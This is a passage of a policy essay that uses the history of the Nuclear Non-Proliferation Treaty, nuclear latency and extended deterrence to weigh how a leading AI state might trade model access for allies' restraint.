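On the traditional account, most countries joined the treaty because the benefits were worth the restraint. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, lists Mexico, Peru, Bolivia and Senegal among the countries that gave up very little. They were at peace with their neighbours, and signing gave them access to American fuel for research reactors.

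Other countries valued their neighbours' restraint more than any technology. In 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that his country could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but did not want to, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. A treaty that bound both countries gave Sweden the assurance it needed about West Germany, and the superpowers did not have to give Sweden anything else in return.

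The historian Francis Gavin puts much more weight on pressure. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), he argues that the United States worked throughout the nuclear age to stop both allies and enemies from getting nuclear weapons, using treaties, coercion and security guarantees. In *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), he doubts that either superpower took its obligations under Articles IV and VI very seriously. Gheorghe's review in the same forum reports Dane Swango's finding that Article IV was a small burden on the United States, because the country kept giving nuclear help wherever that suited its wider interests.

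Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the two accounts. The superpowers could coerce the holdouts only because there were few of them. Most states complied willingly, but they needed to know that somebody would stop the holdouts. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers began to collude after seeing how troublesome their own allies became once they had nuclear weapons. Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, finds this unconvincing. He gives more weight to the Soviet Union's growing nuclear strength, which made Washington more anxious to avoid war, and to Moscow's fear of a nuclear West Germany. On either view, the superpowers wanted other countries' restraint badly enough to enforce it, and they got most of it without giving much in return.

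Verdier's model explains why the superpowers would offer different terms to different countries. Suppose a bomb would be worth 10 to a country in its rivalry with a neighbour, building it would cost 3, and sanctions for staying outside the treaty would do 4 worth of harm. Building the bomb would leave the country 3 better off, so it would join the treaty for a reward of at least 3. A country with a milder rivalry might value the bomb at only 5, and it would join for nothing. Offering every country 3 would be wasteful, so the superpowers offered modest terms to all and made private deals with those that needed more.

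South Korea needed more persuading. When it planned to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for a bomb, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea dropped the plan. No acceptable combination of rewards and threats was enough for a third group, which included Israel and Pakistan. The superpowers left these states out and penalised them.

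An AI bargain would probably divide countries in much the same way, with South Korea and the Netherlands holding out for private terms and facing private threats.

### Whether benefits or threats bought restraint

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they also faced a military threat. If the help had encouraged restraint, they should have been less likely to do so. Fuhrmann developed the argument in *Atomic Assistance* (2012). The help had given these countries reactors, trained scientists and confidence that they could succeed.

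In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the closest thing to a direct reward under Article IV. They found that states receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle (the production and reprocessing of reactor fuel) were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

A government that already wanted a bomb had good reason to ask for civil technology first, so these results do not prove that the help caused the weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to acquire weapons. He suggests that such programmes attract scrutiny and give foreign suppliers something to withhold. Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that sharing technology does not by itself produce restraint.

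The evidence for sanctions is stronger, although they appear to fail when states impose them. Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) compares countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and examines the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail. Once American law made sanctions against would-be nuclear states a credible threat in the late 1970s, countries that depended on the United States for trade or protection no longer started weapons programmes. The countries that still did were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, so sanctions rarely stopped them.

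Rewards may work better when combined with threats. Rupal Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* (2020) uses statistical comparisons and case studies, including Iran and North Korea, to examine why states abandon nuclear weapons programmes. It concludes that rewards are most effective when the state also faces a credible threat of military force.

Iran's experience shows how such a deal can end. In 2015 it accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran then exceeded them by a wide margin. A government considering an American offer of AI in exchange for restraint would have good reason to remember both the American withdrawal and Iran's response.

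Miller's result also suggests that the leader might get more restraint from a recipient's fear of losing AI benefits than from its gratitude for them. Cheap access would make a country more dependent on American models, and the threat of losing them would then deter it from building its own.

### What the nuclear states delivered

Members have received a good deal of peaceful technology under Article IV, including radiotherapy equipment and research reactors, and about thirty countries run nuclear power plants. The most sensitive technology has been harder to get. In 1974 India, which had refused to sign the treaty, exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of equipment for enriching uranium and separating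 plutonium.

Exporters did not always do what the United States wanted. West Germany, for example, resisted American pressure to cancel a large nuclear deal with Brazil. Over time, though, the suppliers' rules closed a loophole that had let countries outside the treaty import technology on easier terms than members. Developing countries have complained ever since that the suppliers took back part of what Article IV had promised. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their rules, which gave it much of the trade that other countries had joined the treaty to get, even though India remained outside it.

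Article V promised non-nuclear members cheap nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals, but almost nobody wanted them once the problems with fallout became clear. A treaty that listed particular AI services might also end up promising benefits that few members want.

Article VI has the weakest record. The world's stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. It has since fallen to about 12,000, mainly because of the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow, and the non-nuclear members contributed little to this reduction.

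The non-nuclear members' best chance to demand more came in 1995, when the NPT's first 25 years ran out. They agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for commitments that included completing a test-ban treaty by 1996. Diplomats finished that treaty on time, but it has never entered into force, and the non-nuclear members can no longer threaten to let the NPT lapse. In 2017 many of them negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

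The latest review conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026, showed how little influence the non-nuclear states have left. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deletions included a call for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which had expired in February. The draft also lost a statement that extending the NPT indefinitely did not entitle the nuclear states to keep their weapons indefinitely.

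Even the weakened draft failed. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that a single regional issue deadlocked the conference, as one had in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House, in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), doubts that removing the Iran dispute would have been enough, because disputes over Ukraine and North Korea could also have blocked agreement. The cuts to the disarmament text support Chatham House's view, since they were unrelated to Iran.

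The treaty remains in force without an agreed document, and most members have stayed in it despite decades of disappointment. That is hard to explain if they accepted restraint in exchange for disarmament. It makes more sense if they mainly wanted their neighbours to stay non-nuclear, or feared the penalties for leaving. Their patience may have limits, however. Kaplow (2014) found that a state's compliance depends partly on the regime's track record.

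### How far the comparison extends to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on AI that draw on this history. One of them, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, proposes an "NPT+" that would combine a limited spread of advanced AI with rules on its use and a share of the benefits. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that the IAEA and the body overseeing the chemical weapons ban both attract members by offering help with peaceful technology, and suggests that an AI agreement could do the same.

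A country that promised not to build frontier AI could be giving up much more than Sweden or Japan gave up in signing the NPT. Both became rich without nuclear weapons, which do not make industry more productive, but frontier AI might make it much more productive. Neighbours' restraint would also be worth less than under the NPT, since Brazil would gain little from knowing that Argentina had no frontier laboratory either. It would be worth more if governments came to believe that frontier AI was dangerous to everyone, as supporters of a treaty against superintelligence do.

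Inspection is another difficulty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT and the IAEA as one of the strongest precedents for controlling AI through its chips. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, also favour controlling hardware, but point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they emit no radiation. Hardware controls also become much less effective once someone publishes a model's weights. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful. He thinks inspectors could reduce the difficulty to a level that nuclear arms control has handled before, if governments prepare the methods in time.

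In Verdier's model, weaker inspections require larger rewards and penalties to deter cheating. In the earlier example, a member that cheated would gain a bomb worth 10 at a cost of 3, for a net gain of 7. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the reward for complying and the penalty for cheating must together be worth at least 14. If they catch only one in ten, the total rises to 70. A leader that could not inspect AI projects well would therefore have to offer much larger rewards, threaten much larger penalties, or prevent cheating by controlling who gets chips.

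An AI leader's advantage would also affect other countries differently. The nuclear states kept building after 1968, but extra American warheads did not make Peru poorer or much less safe. The two superpowers could each destroy the other, which gave them a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz summarises them, think the NPT became possible only once that was true. They contrast it with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They warn that rivals would see an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead as the same kind of attempt.

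An AI leader's advantage could keep growing while other countries kept their promises, so a deal that looked fair in the first year might look very poor by the fifth. The restraint could be set to expire unless both sides renewed it, an idea suggested by the NPT's original 25-year limit. The period would have to be much shorter for AI, and expiry would help only a country that could still restart its own programme.

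A single dominant state would also have no equal to help with enforcement. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that cooperation between the superpowers supported the nuclear regime and that their rivalry is now eroding it. If China kept supplying capable models to countries that Washington had cut off, American penalties would lose much of their effect.

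Finally, nuclear suppliers can share the useful part of the technology and hold back much of the dangerous part. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, whereas weapons usually need about 90%. A country can therefore buy fuel and generate electricity without owning an enrichment plant. AI is harder to divide, because a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker. Washington's June order covered Fable 5 as well as Mythos 5, even though Fable had stronger safeguards.

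Selling access to a model while keeping its weights is probably the closest equivalent to selling reactor fuel, and it leaves the buyer similarly dependent on the seller. Some NPT members avoided this dependence by building their own enrichment plants, which they opened to inspectors. This left them with much of the ability to make a bomb, even though they had promised not to make one.

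## Whether an AI capability can be held in reserve, as some states hold a nuclear one

A country with nuclear latency could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but has not done so. It keeps its treaty promises and runs its power stations like other countries, yet other governments have to consider what it would do in an emergency. Some middle powers might want the same position in AI. They would keep a capability too small to compete with the leader's in normal times but large enough to expand if Washington stopped selling to them.

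### What Japan has, and how long a bomb would take

To make a usable nuclear weapon, a country has to obtain highly enriched uranium or plutonium, build it into a warhead, and fit the warhead to a missile or aircraft. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, treats the first step as by far the hardest, so he looks for plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from spent fuel. He finds about 250 of them in 33 countries since the 1940s. In almost every year, far more countries could make bomb material than had bombs.

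Japan can do both, and its satellite rockets use much of the technology of long-range missiles. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gives the country's stock of separated plutonium as 44.4 tons at the end of 2025. Of this, 34.5 tons were in Britain and France, whose plants had separated it from Japanese power companies' spent fuel. The 9.9 tons in Japan would be enough for more than 1,200 bombs at the IAEA's yardstick of 8 kilograms each. It would be awkward to work with, because only about two-thirds of it is fissile, compared with more than 90% of weapons-grade plutonium.

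Japan built up this capability with American consent. It ratified the NPT in 1976, after the United States gave it much more freedom to reprocess fuel (Samuels and Schoff 2013). The plutonium is officially for power stations, and in June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. Hughes (2008) doubts that Japan ever pursued nuclear hedging as a coherent national strategy, so an American official who assumes the stockpile is part of a plan may be wrong.

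Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear bomb vary widely. The US Defense Intelligence Agency said in 1999 that Japan could have a crude device within a year. In Reuters' *Trump shock spurs Japan to think about the unthinkable* (2025), a senior Japanese lawmaker says six months, while an American analyst estimates a couple of years for a device small enough to fit on a missile. Arms Control Wonk's *How long would it take Japan?* (2006) describes press reports of an internal Japanese study that put a prototype three to five years away, though the government denied that the study existed. The blog tried to trace the popular six-month figure but found no clear origin.

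Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, estimates that Japan would need six months to a year to build a uranium weapon and up to two years to build a plutonium one (*How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan's Nuclear Strategy*, Korea Economic Institute of America, 2026). An arsenal that could survive a Chinese attack would take much longer.

### What happened to Iran

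Iran also stopped short of a bomb, but with very different results. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani once predicted that Iran's neighbours would "draw the proper conclusion" when it mastered producing nuclear fuel. By 13 June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to the IAEA estimate in EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). With further enrichment, that would have been enough for about ten bombs.

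On that day Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States later joined. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's known enrichment plants. IAEA inspectors had planned to visit the remaining one, at Isfahan, on the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the inspectors had still not seen the plant and did not know exactly where it was. The bombing set the programme back, but Iran's enemies now know less about what is left of it.

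Ankit Panda, whom KEI quotes, argues that Iran was close enough to a weapon to justify an attack but unwilling to build one, which might have prevented the attack. Japan had opened its plants to inspectors, and anyone who attacked it would have had to face the United States. Comparing the two countries therefore shows little about how much protection latency gives by itself, but it does suggest that latency is dangerous for a country that has no powerful ally and whose enemies believe it is working toward a bomb.

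### What latency is supposed to achieve

Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three kinds of threat. A country can threaten to arm itself if others provoke it, as a Yugoslav general did in 1977 when he said that whether his country built a bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". It can threaten to build a bomb during a long war and then use it. Or it can leave an enemy unsure whether it already has one. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander Norman Schwarzkopf worried that Iraq might use a nuclear device on his troops, although Iraq had none.

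The main weakness of the first two threats is that they take time to carry out. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and probably no non-nuclear country today could assemble a bomb that quickly.

A country can also use latency to put pressure on its own protector, which is closer to what middle powers would want from AI. During the Cold War, Japanese officials threatened to keep their nuclear programme unrestricted while pressing the United States to return Okinawa. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that such threats work best at a middling level of capability. A country with one research reactor attracts little notice when it threatens to build a bomb. A country with a nearly finished bomb is more convincing, but it will struggle to persuade Washington that it would stop in return for concessions. Volpe concludes from the cases of South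 Korea, Japan and North Korea that a country's bargaining position is strongest around the point where it can make fissile material.

In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang classifies hedging countries by their circumstances. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of the book, sets out the categories:

- A technical hedger faces no acute threat and simply keeps the relevant technology.
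- An insurance hedger faces a threat but has a great power's formal protection, and would build a bomb if that protection failed.
- A hard hedger faces a threat without such protection, but its politicians have not agreed to build a bomb.

Narang considers Japan an insurance hedger. Whenever its surroundings have become more dangerous, he says, Japanese leaders have hinted that they might build a bomb, and the United States has renewed its guarantee.

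### Whether latency works

Fuhrmann tested how nuclear latency, the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, affected pairs of rival countries between 1946 and 2010. He used their votes at the United Nations to measure how similar their foreign policies were before and after one of them gained this ability. The similarity rose by 8–12% for at least the next six years if that country was not racing to build a bomb, but fell by 10–32% if it was.

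Restrained latent countries also experienced fewer international crises, and those allied with the United States eventually hosted more American troops. Countries racing for a bomb faced a significant risk of preventive attack. These results favour Japan's approach over Iran's, but UN votes are an indirect measure of influence. It is also easier to judge which countries were "restrained" in hindsight, when it is known whether they built a bomb.

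Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark were more pessimistic in 2017. In an abstract reproduced by the Rising Powers Initiative, they write that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Fuhrmann objects that such studies do not identify the conditions under which latency helps. Both sides accept that latency can provoke other countries, although Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, calls attacks on nuclear facilities relatively rare.

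A country would probably be in the most danger once it began to build the capability it had held in reserve. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026), in *Tokyo's Nuclear Dilemma*, expect that if Japan set out to build a bomb, China could punish Japanese companies, mass forces near disputed islands or even attack before Japan had a survivable arsenal. Japan may therefore benefit more from keeping the option to build a bomb than from building one.

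### What an AI reserve would consist of

An AI reserve would need plenty of chips, a secure data centre at home, a model not far behind the frontier, and engineers who had recently trained a large model. In normal times the country would buy American AI for most purposes and use its own for a few sensitive ones. If Washington cut off access, the engineers would use the chips to train a better model, and hospitals, banks and ministries would switch to it.

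Such a reserve would deter a cut-off mostly by reducing the harm it would do, so Washington would have less to gain from threatening one. Nuclear latency, by contrast, deters an attack by threatening the aggressor with terrible harm. An AI reserve might also carry a small threat of punishment, because a country that lost access could become a competitor or publish its model's weights. That would annoy American companies, but it would not frighten Washington as a new nuclear arsenal would.

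A memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, drawing on a workshop in June 2026, suggests that AI sovereignty "may serve as a deterrent" against losing access to frontier AI. According to the memo, though, countries would get this deterrent from scarce minerals, cheap energy, a large market or valuable local data rather than from a model held in reserve. It also warns that a country might be able to use such leverage only once, because AI providers would then find alternatives.

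### Why the reserve decays

An AI capability held in reserve loses value much faster than Japan's option to build nuclear weapons. A bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city, but much of the value of an AI reserve depends on what other countries' models can do.

Suppose a country builds a cluster of chips today that could match the world's largest training run, and adds nothing to it. If the compute used for frontier training grows by a factor of *g* each year, the cluster will equal 1/*g*^*t* of the frontier after *t* years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that *g* had been between four and five. Leading laboratories rarely publish how much compute they use, so the present rate could be lower, and the table includes a much slower rate.

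| Yearly growth in frontier training compute | Cluster's share after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Fourfold | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Fivefold | 1/5 | 1/25 | 1/125 |

If the original training run took three months and the computing power used in frontier runs quadruples every year, the same cluster would need four years to match a frontier run from two years later. By the time it finished, frontier runs would have grown another 256-fold. To keep up, the country would have to join the race by quadrupling its own cluster every year.

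A model would probably fall behind more slowly than these fractions suggest, because better training methods let engineers do more with the same chips. The Stanford memo distinguishes uses for which a "good enough" model will do from those that require a frontier model. A two-year-old model could still process tax returns, but it might be nearly useless for cyber defence.

### Thresholds, copies and inspectors

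| | Nuclear reserve | AI reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest part to obtain | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Large numbers of advanced chips |
| Recognised threshold | Making fissile material, then testing a bomb | None |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the weights can copy the model |
| Foreign control | Little, once the material and plants are at home | Installed chips keep running, but suppliers can block new ones |
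| Inspection | IAEA inspectors account for the material | No agreed system |

The missing threshold makes Volpe's kind of bargain harder. When the United States pressed South Korea to give up its French reprocessing plant, both governments knew what the plant could do. The line Canada could promise not to cross in AI is less obvious. It could promise to limit the compute used to train a model, but as methods improved, engineers could build more capable models within that limit.

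Software is easy to copy, so an attacker could not eliminate a model by bombing one data centre if a copy existed elsewhere. An ally could also lend its own model within hours. But a spy could steal a reserve model just as quickly. Any country can already download a capable Chinese open-weight model, so a government gains little bargaining power by threatening to acquire one.

Dependence on foreign chips is a bigger problem. Japan could not count on the plutonium it keeps in Britain and France during a crisis, and access to rented data centres abroad would be just as uncertain. Washington could also block sales of new Nvidia chips, so a country would have to buy the extra chips for its reserve in advance, and they would become outdated while they sat there.

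Nuclear inspections help Japan reassure its neighbours, but there is no equivalent for AI. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Volpe and Jane Vaynman argue that AI is harder to inspect. Nuclear plants are visible and have a narrow range of uses, whereas civilian and military AI are often the same system, so inspectors would have to pry into a country's commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military AI recognisable. The lack of inspection may not matter much for a modest reserve, since Washington is more likely to restrict Canada's chip supply than to attack a Canadian data centre. It would matter more if governments came to fear AI as they fear nuclear weapons.

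### Which countries could use the idea

Civilian industry can support an AI reserve much as it supports a nuclear one. Japan's power companies separated most of the country's plutonium for fuel, which gave Japan the option of building a bomb without having to fund a weapons programme. An AI reserve that sat idle until an emergency would lose its engineers, and nobody would know how to use its model. It would work better as part of a domestic AI industry with regular customers, but such an industry is hard to create while most customers prefer American models.

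Insurance hedging also makes sense for AI if a country aims to survive a cut-off rather than match the leader. Volpe's argument for a middling capability applies too, though more loosely. A country can't credibly say it would manage alone if it has no chips or engineers, but it might lose its supply of chips if it built a serious rival to the American laboratories.

*Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026) names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as particularly well placed to benefit from nuclear latency. The same three countries make optics, lithography machines and chemicals that American AI depends on. Their place in the supply chain is probably a better reserve for them than a national model, because the United States would need years to replace what they supply. They would still have to be willing to use that leverage against a country that protects them, and Japan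 has never had to choose between its nuclear option and its American alliance.

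## Whether protection by a leading ally can replace a capability of one's own

Japan could build nuclear weapons but can go without them because the United States has promised to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Strategists call this extended deterrence. An American AI guarantee might work similarly. The United States would use the best American models to protect its allies' ministries, banks and power grids, and the allies would feel less need to train their own.

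### Convincing the enemy and reassuring the ally

A promise to protect an ally deters an enemy only if the enemy believes the protector would retaliate, which is hard to believe when the enemy could strike back. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, defending Paris might have meant losing New York. President Charles de Gaulle raised this problem with President Kennedy in 1961. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how American garrisons made retaliation more believable. The few thousand American soldiers in West Berlin could never have held the city, but a Soviet attack would have killed many of them, and any president would have found their deaths hard to ignore.

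A promise of protection usually has to be more convincing to the protected country than to its enemy. A small chance of nuclear war may be enough to stop an attacker, but a country that expects only a small chance of rescue will look for better protection. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the late 1960s, reckoned that it took 5% credibility to deter the Russians and 95% to reassure the Europeans.

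### How Britain lost American cooperation and regained it

Britain's experience after the Second World War is the closest precedent for an AI cut-off. In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in atomic bomb research. Their MAUD committee reported that a uranium bomb was feasible, and President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. British officials hesitated, thinking they had more to give than to gain. By the time they changed their minds, the Manhattan Project had overtaken British work, and in early 1943 its managers stopped sharing most of their information.

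Winston Churchill protested for months before the Quebec Agreement of August 1943 restored cooperation and gave each country a veto over the other's use of the bomb. British scientists then joined the laboratory at Los Alamos. In September 1944, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed at Hyde Park that full collaboration would continue after the war until both governments decided to end it.

Roosevelt died the following April. Few other Americans knew about the Hyde Park agreement, and officials mislaid the American copy. In August 1946 President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country. Like the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, it made no exception for Britain. Senator Brien McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no such law if Congress had known about the Quebec Agreement.

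British ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb. A few months earlier, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin had told colleagues that he did not want any successor to be talked to by an American secretary of state the way he had just been. Britain also kept bargaining with the United States. In 1948 it gave up its veto over American use of the bomb and let the United States take two years' output of uranium from the Belgian Congo, in return for information on a short list of topics. Britain got little more information for some time, partly because Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists it had sent to Los Alamos, confessed in 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union.

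Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan flew to Washington within weeks, and President Eisenhower agreed to seek a change in the law. Britain tested a powerful hydrogen bomb that November. The amended Act let the United States share weapon designs only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, and Britain was the only one that had. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, almost twelve years after the cut-off.

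Britain soon found that it could lose access without any American decision to deny it. In 1960 it cancelled its own ballistic missile, Blue Streak, and arranged to buy Skybolt, an air-launched missile the United States was developing. The Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt in December 1962 after failed tests and rising costs. The United States had other missiles, but Britain had planned the future of its deterrent around this one. Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau that month, and Kennedy promised him Polaris missiles, which Britain would fit with its own warheads and carry on submarines it built. Britain would assign the submarines to NATO but could use them independently if its supreme national interests were at stake. The first submarine went on patrol in 1968.

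The wording of the 1958 law is strong evidence that Britain regained access partly because it had built a weapon. But Sputnik had made the Americans more willing to pool their work, and Britain was about to host 60 American Thor missiles. France tested a bomb in February 1960, and the United States refused it comparable help for more than a decade. So an ally probably needed a weapon of its own, but it also had to be trusted and useful.

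A national AI model might win a government better treatment from Washington, but the government would have less time to build it than Britain had to build its bomb. Britain had twelve years, and its first bomb was still a formidable weapon when talks resumed. A government that took even three years to catch up with a 2026 model would have little that Washington wanted.

### France, West Germany and South Korea

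France had an American guarantee through NATO but built its own nuclear force anyway. Its governments had begun preparing for a bomb in the mid-1950s, and American pressure on Britain and France during the Suez crisis strengthened the case for one. De Gaulle wanted to be able to do more damage than conquering France would be worth, and he did not try to match the Soviet arsenal. In 1966 he took France out of NATO's integrated military command but kept it in the alliance, so it still benefited from American protection. At first, the French force also relied on tanker aircraft bought from the United States to refuel its bombers.

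West Germany faced a greater Soviet threat and had much less freedom. In 1954 it promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but in 1957 and 1958 it discussed producing them jointly with France and Italy, until de Gaulle ended the talks. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), by the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy, argues that West Germany later gave way because it depended on American troops and Washington threatened to withdraw support. The usual explanation is that American protection made a German bomb unnecessary, but Gerzhoy argues that West German leaders doubted this protection would last. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. It also got a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discuss nuclear policy, but no power to order a launch.

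South Korea's nuclear weapons programme was closely tied to American troop movements. In 1970 the Nixon administration announced that it would withdraw about 20,000 soldiers, despite President Park Chung-hee's objections. Park then started a secret weapons programme. He gave up the French reprocessing plant in 1976 under American pressure, but some related work continued. President Carter revived South Korean fears in 1977 by announcing that the remaining ground troops would leave, then suspended the withdrawal in 1979. Park's assassination that October brought the general Chun Doo-hwan to power. Chun wanted American support for his new government and closed what remained of the programme in the early 1980s.

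President Yoon Suk Yeol reopened the question in January 2023, when he suggested that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew. In the Washington Declaration that April, the United States agreed to set up a Nuclear Consultative Group with South Korea and to send a ballistic missile submarine to visit, and South Korea reaffirmed its promise not to build a bomb. The submarine docked in Busan in July, the first such visit in about four decades. But the American president still has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and around seven in ten South Koreans have continued to say in surveys that they want a national bomb.

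### Whether guarantees reduce weapons programmes

Two statistical studies support the idea that guarantees discourage proliferation. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) compares countries from 1945 to 2000 and finds that those with a guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) separates kinds of commitment and finds a restraining effect when the protector stations nuclear weapons on the ally's territory. The size of these effects is uncertain because only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so a few cases can change the estimates a lot.

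Comparing protected and unprotected countries can also mislead, because guarantees aren't given at random. Suppose that 40% of threatened countries would start a weapons programme without a guarantee and 20% would with one, while 5% of safe countries would start one. If all the threatened countries have guarantees and none of the safe ones do, 20% of protected countries and 5% of unprotected ones will start programmes. Guarantees will then appear to quadruple the risk, even though they halve it for threatened countries. The comparison can also overstate how well guarantees work, if the protector offers them mainly to countries that have already agreed not to build a bomb.

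Researchers can adjust for the threats they can measure, but they have more difficulty telling reassurance from coercion, since both would make protected countries less likely to build weapons. If Gerzhoy is right, allies refrain from building them largely because they fear losing their protection. Miller found a similar effect from the threat of sanctions.

### What an AI shelter would consist of

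The most useful protection would be defensive. The leader's models would search for flaws in the software of an ally's hospitals and power stations and help engineers repair them before attackers found them. The leader would also share warnings of attacks and of dangerous behaviour by AI systems. Ministries and utilities that passed security checks could use models too risky for general sale. In return, the ally would follow common rules for protecting those models from theft and misuse.

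Protection of this kind would avoid much of the difficulty of convincing the enemy that Washington would retaliate for the ally. A repaired flaw keeps attackers out even if they doubt that it would, and the flaw stays repaired if the ally later loses access to the models. But new models find new flaws, so the ally needs to know that it will get those models too.

Leicht told 80,000 Hours that allies could realistically ask for commercial access parity, a guarantee that their markets get the same models as the American market. If Washington lets thousands of lightly vetted American firms use a model, it will struggle to argue that British firms are too dangerous to have it. An ally could write the guarantee into a contract with an AI company in return for a large data centre, ideally finished within two years. The company would then have a reason to lobby Washington against a cut-off.

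Parity is harder for governments to get because it involves models that the US government considers important to national security. Leicht expects the United States to set the security standards, which would cover ties to China as well as cyber defences. His interviewer, Tom Reed, mentioned a Wired report that the June order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials accused of having links to China. An ally could therefore lose access because of its telephone company's business ties.

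The leader's intelligence agencies may have another reason to delay allies' access to a new model. Leicht's *Cut Off* points out that an agency holding secret software flaws would want to know which of them the model could find, so that it could use those flaws before others fixed them. An ally with early access might fix them first.

Unrelated disputes can also disrupt agreements with the US government. Leicht says negotiations over the UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal ran into difficulty in December 2025, when American officials brought food safety standards into the talks. He therefore prefers contracts with companies, but a company cannot promise government-level access unless the US government permits it.

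### What allied governments received in 2026

Britain's access was good at first. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, was one of the first organisations outside the United States to examine the original Mythos, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Britain had no comparable model to offer, so its testing expertise may have helped it get access.

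Other allies gained access in June. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* gives a list, from the Financial Times via TechCrunch, of 14 countries with participating organisations, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Many participants were companies or non-profits that maintain widely used software, and Anthropic required each new participant to meet its security requirements first. Australian security agencies also had access, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos*.

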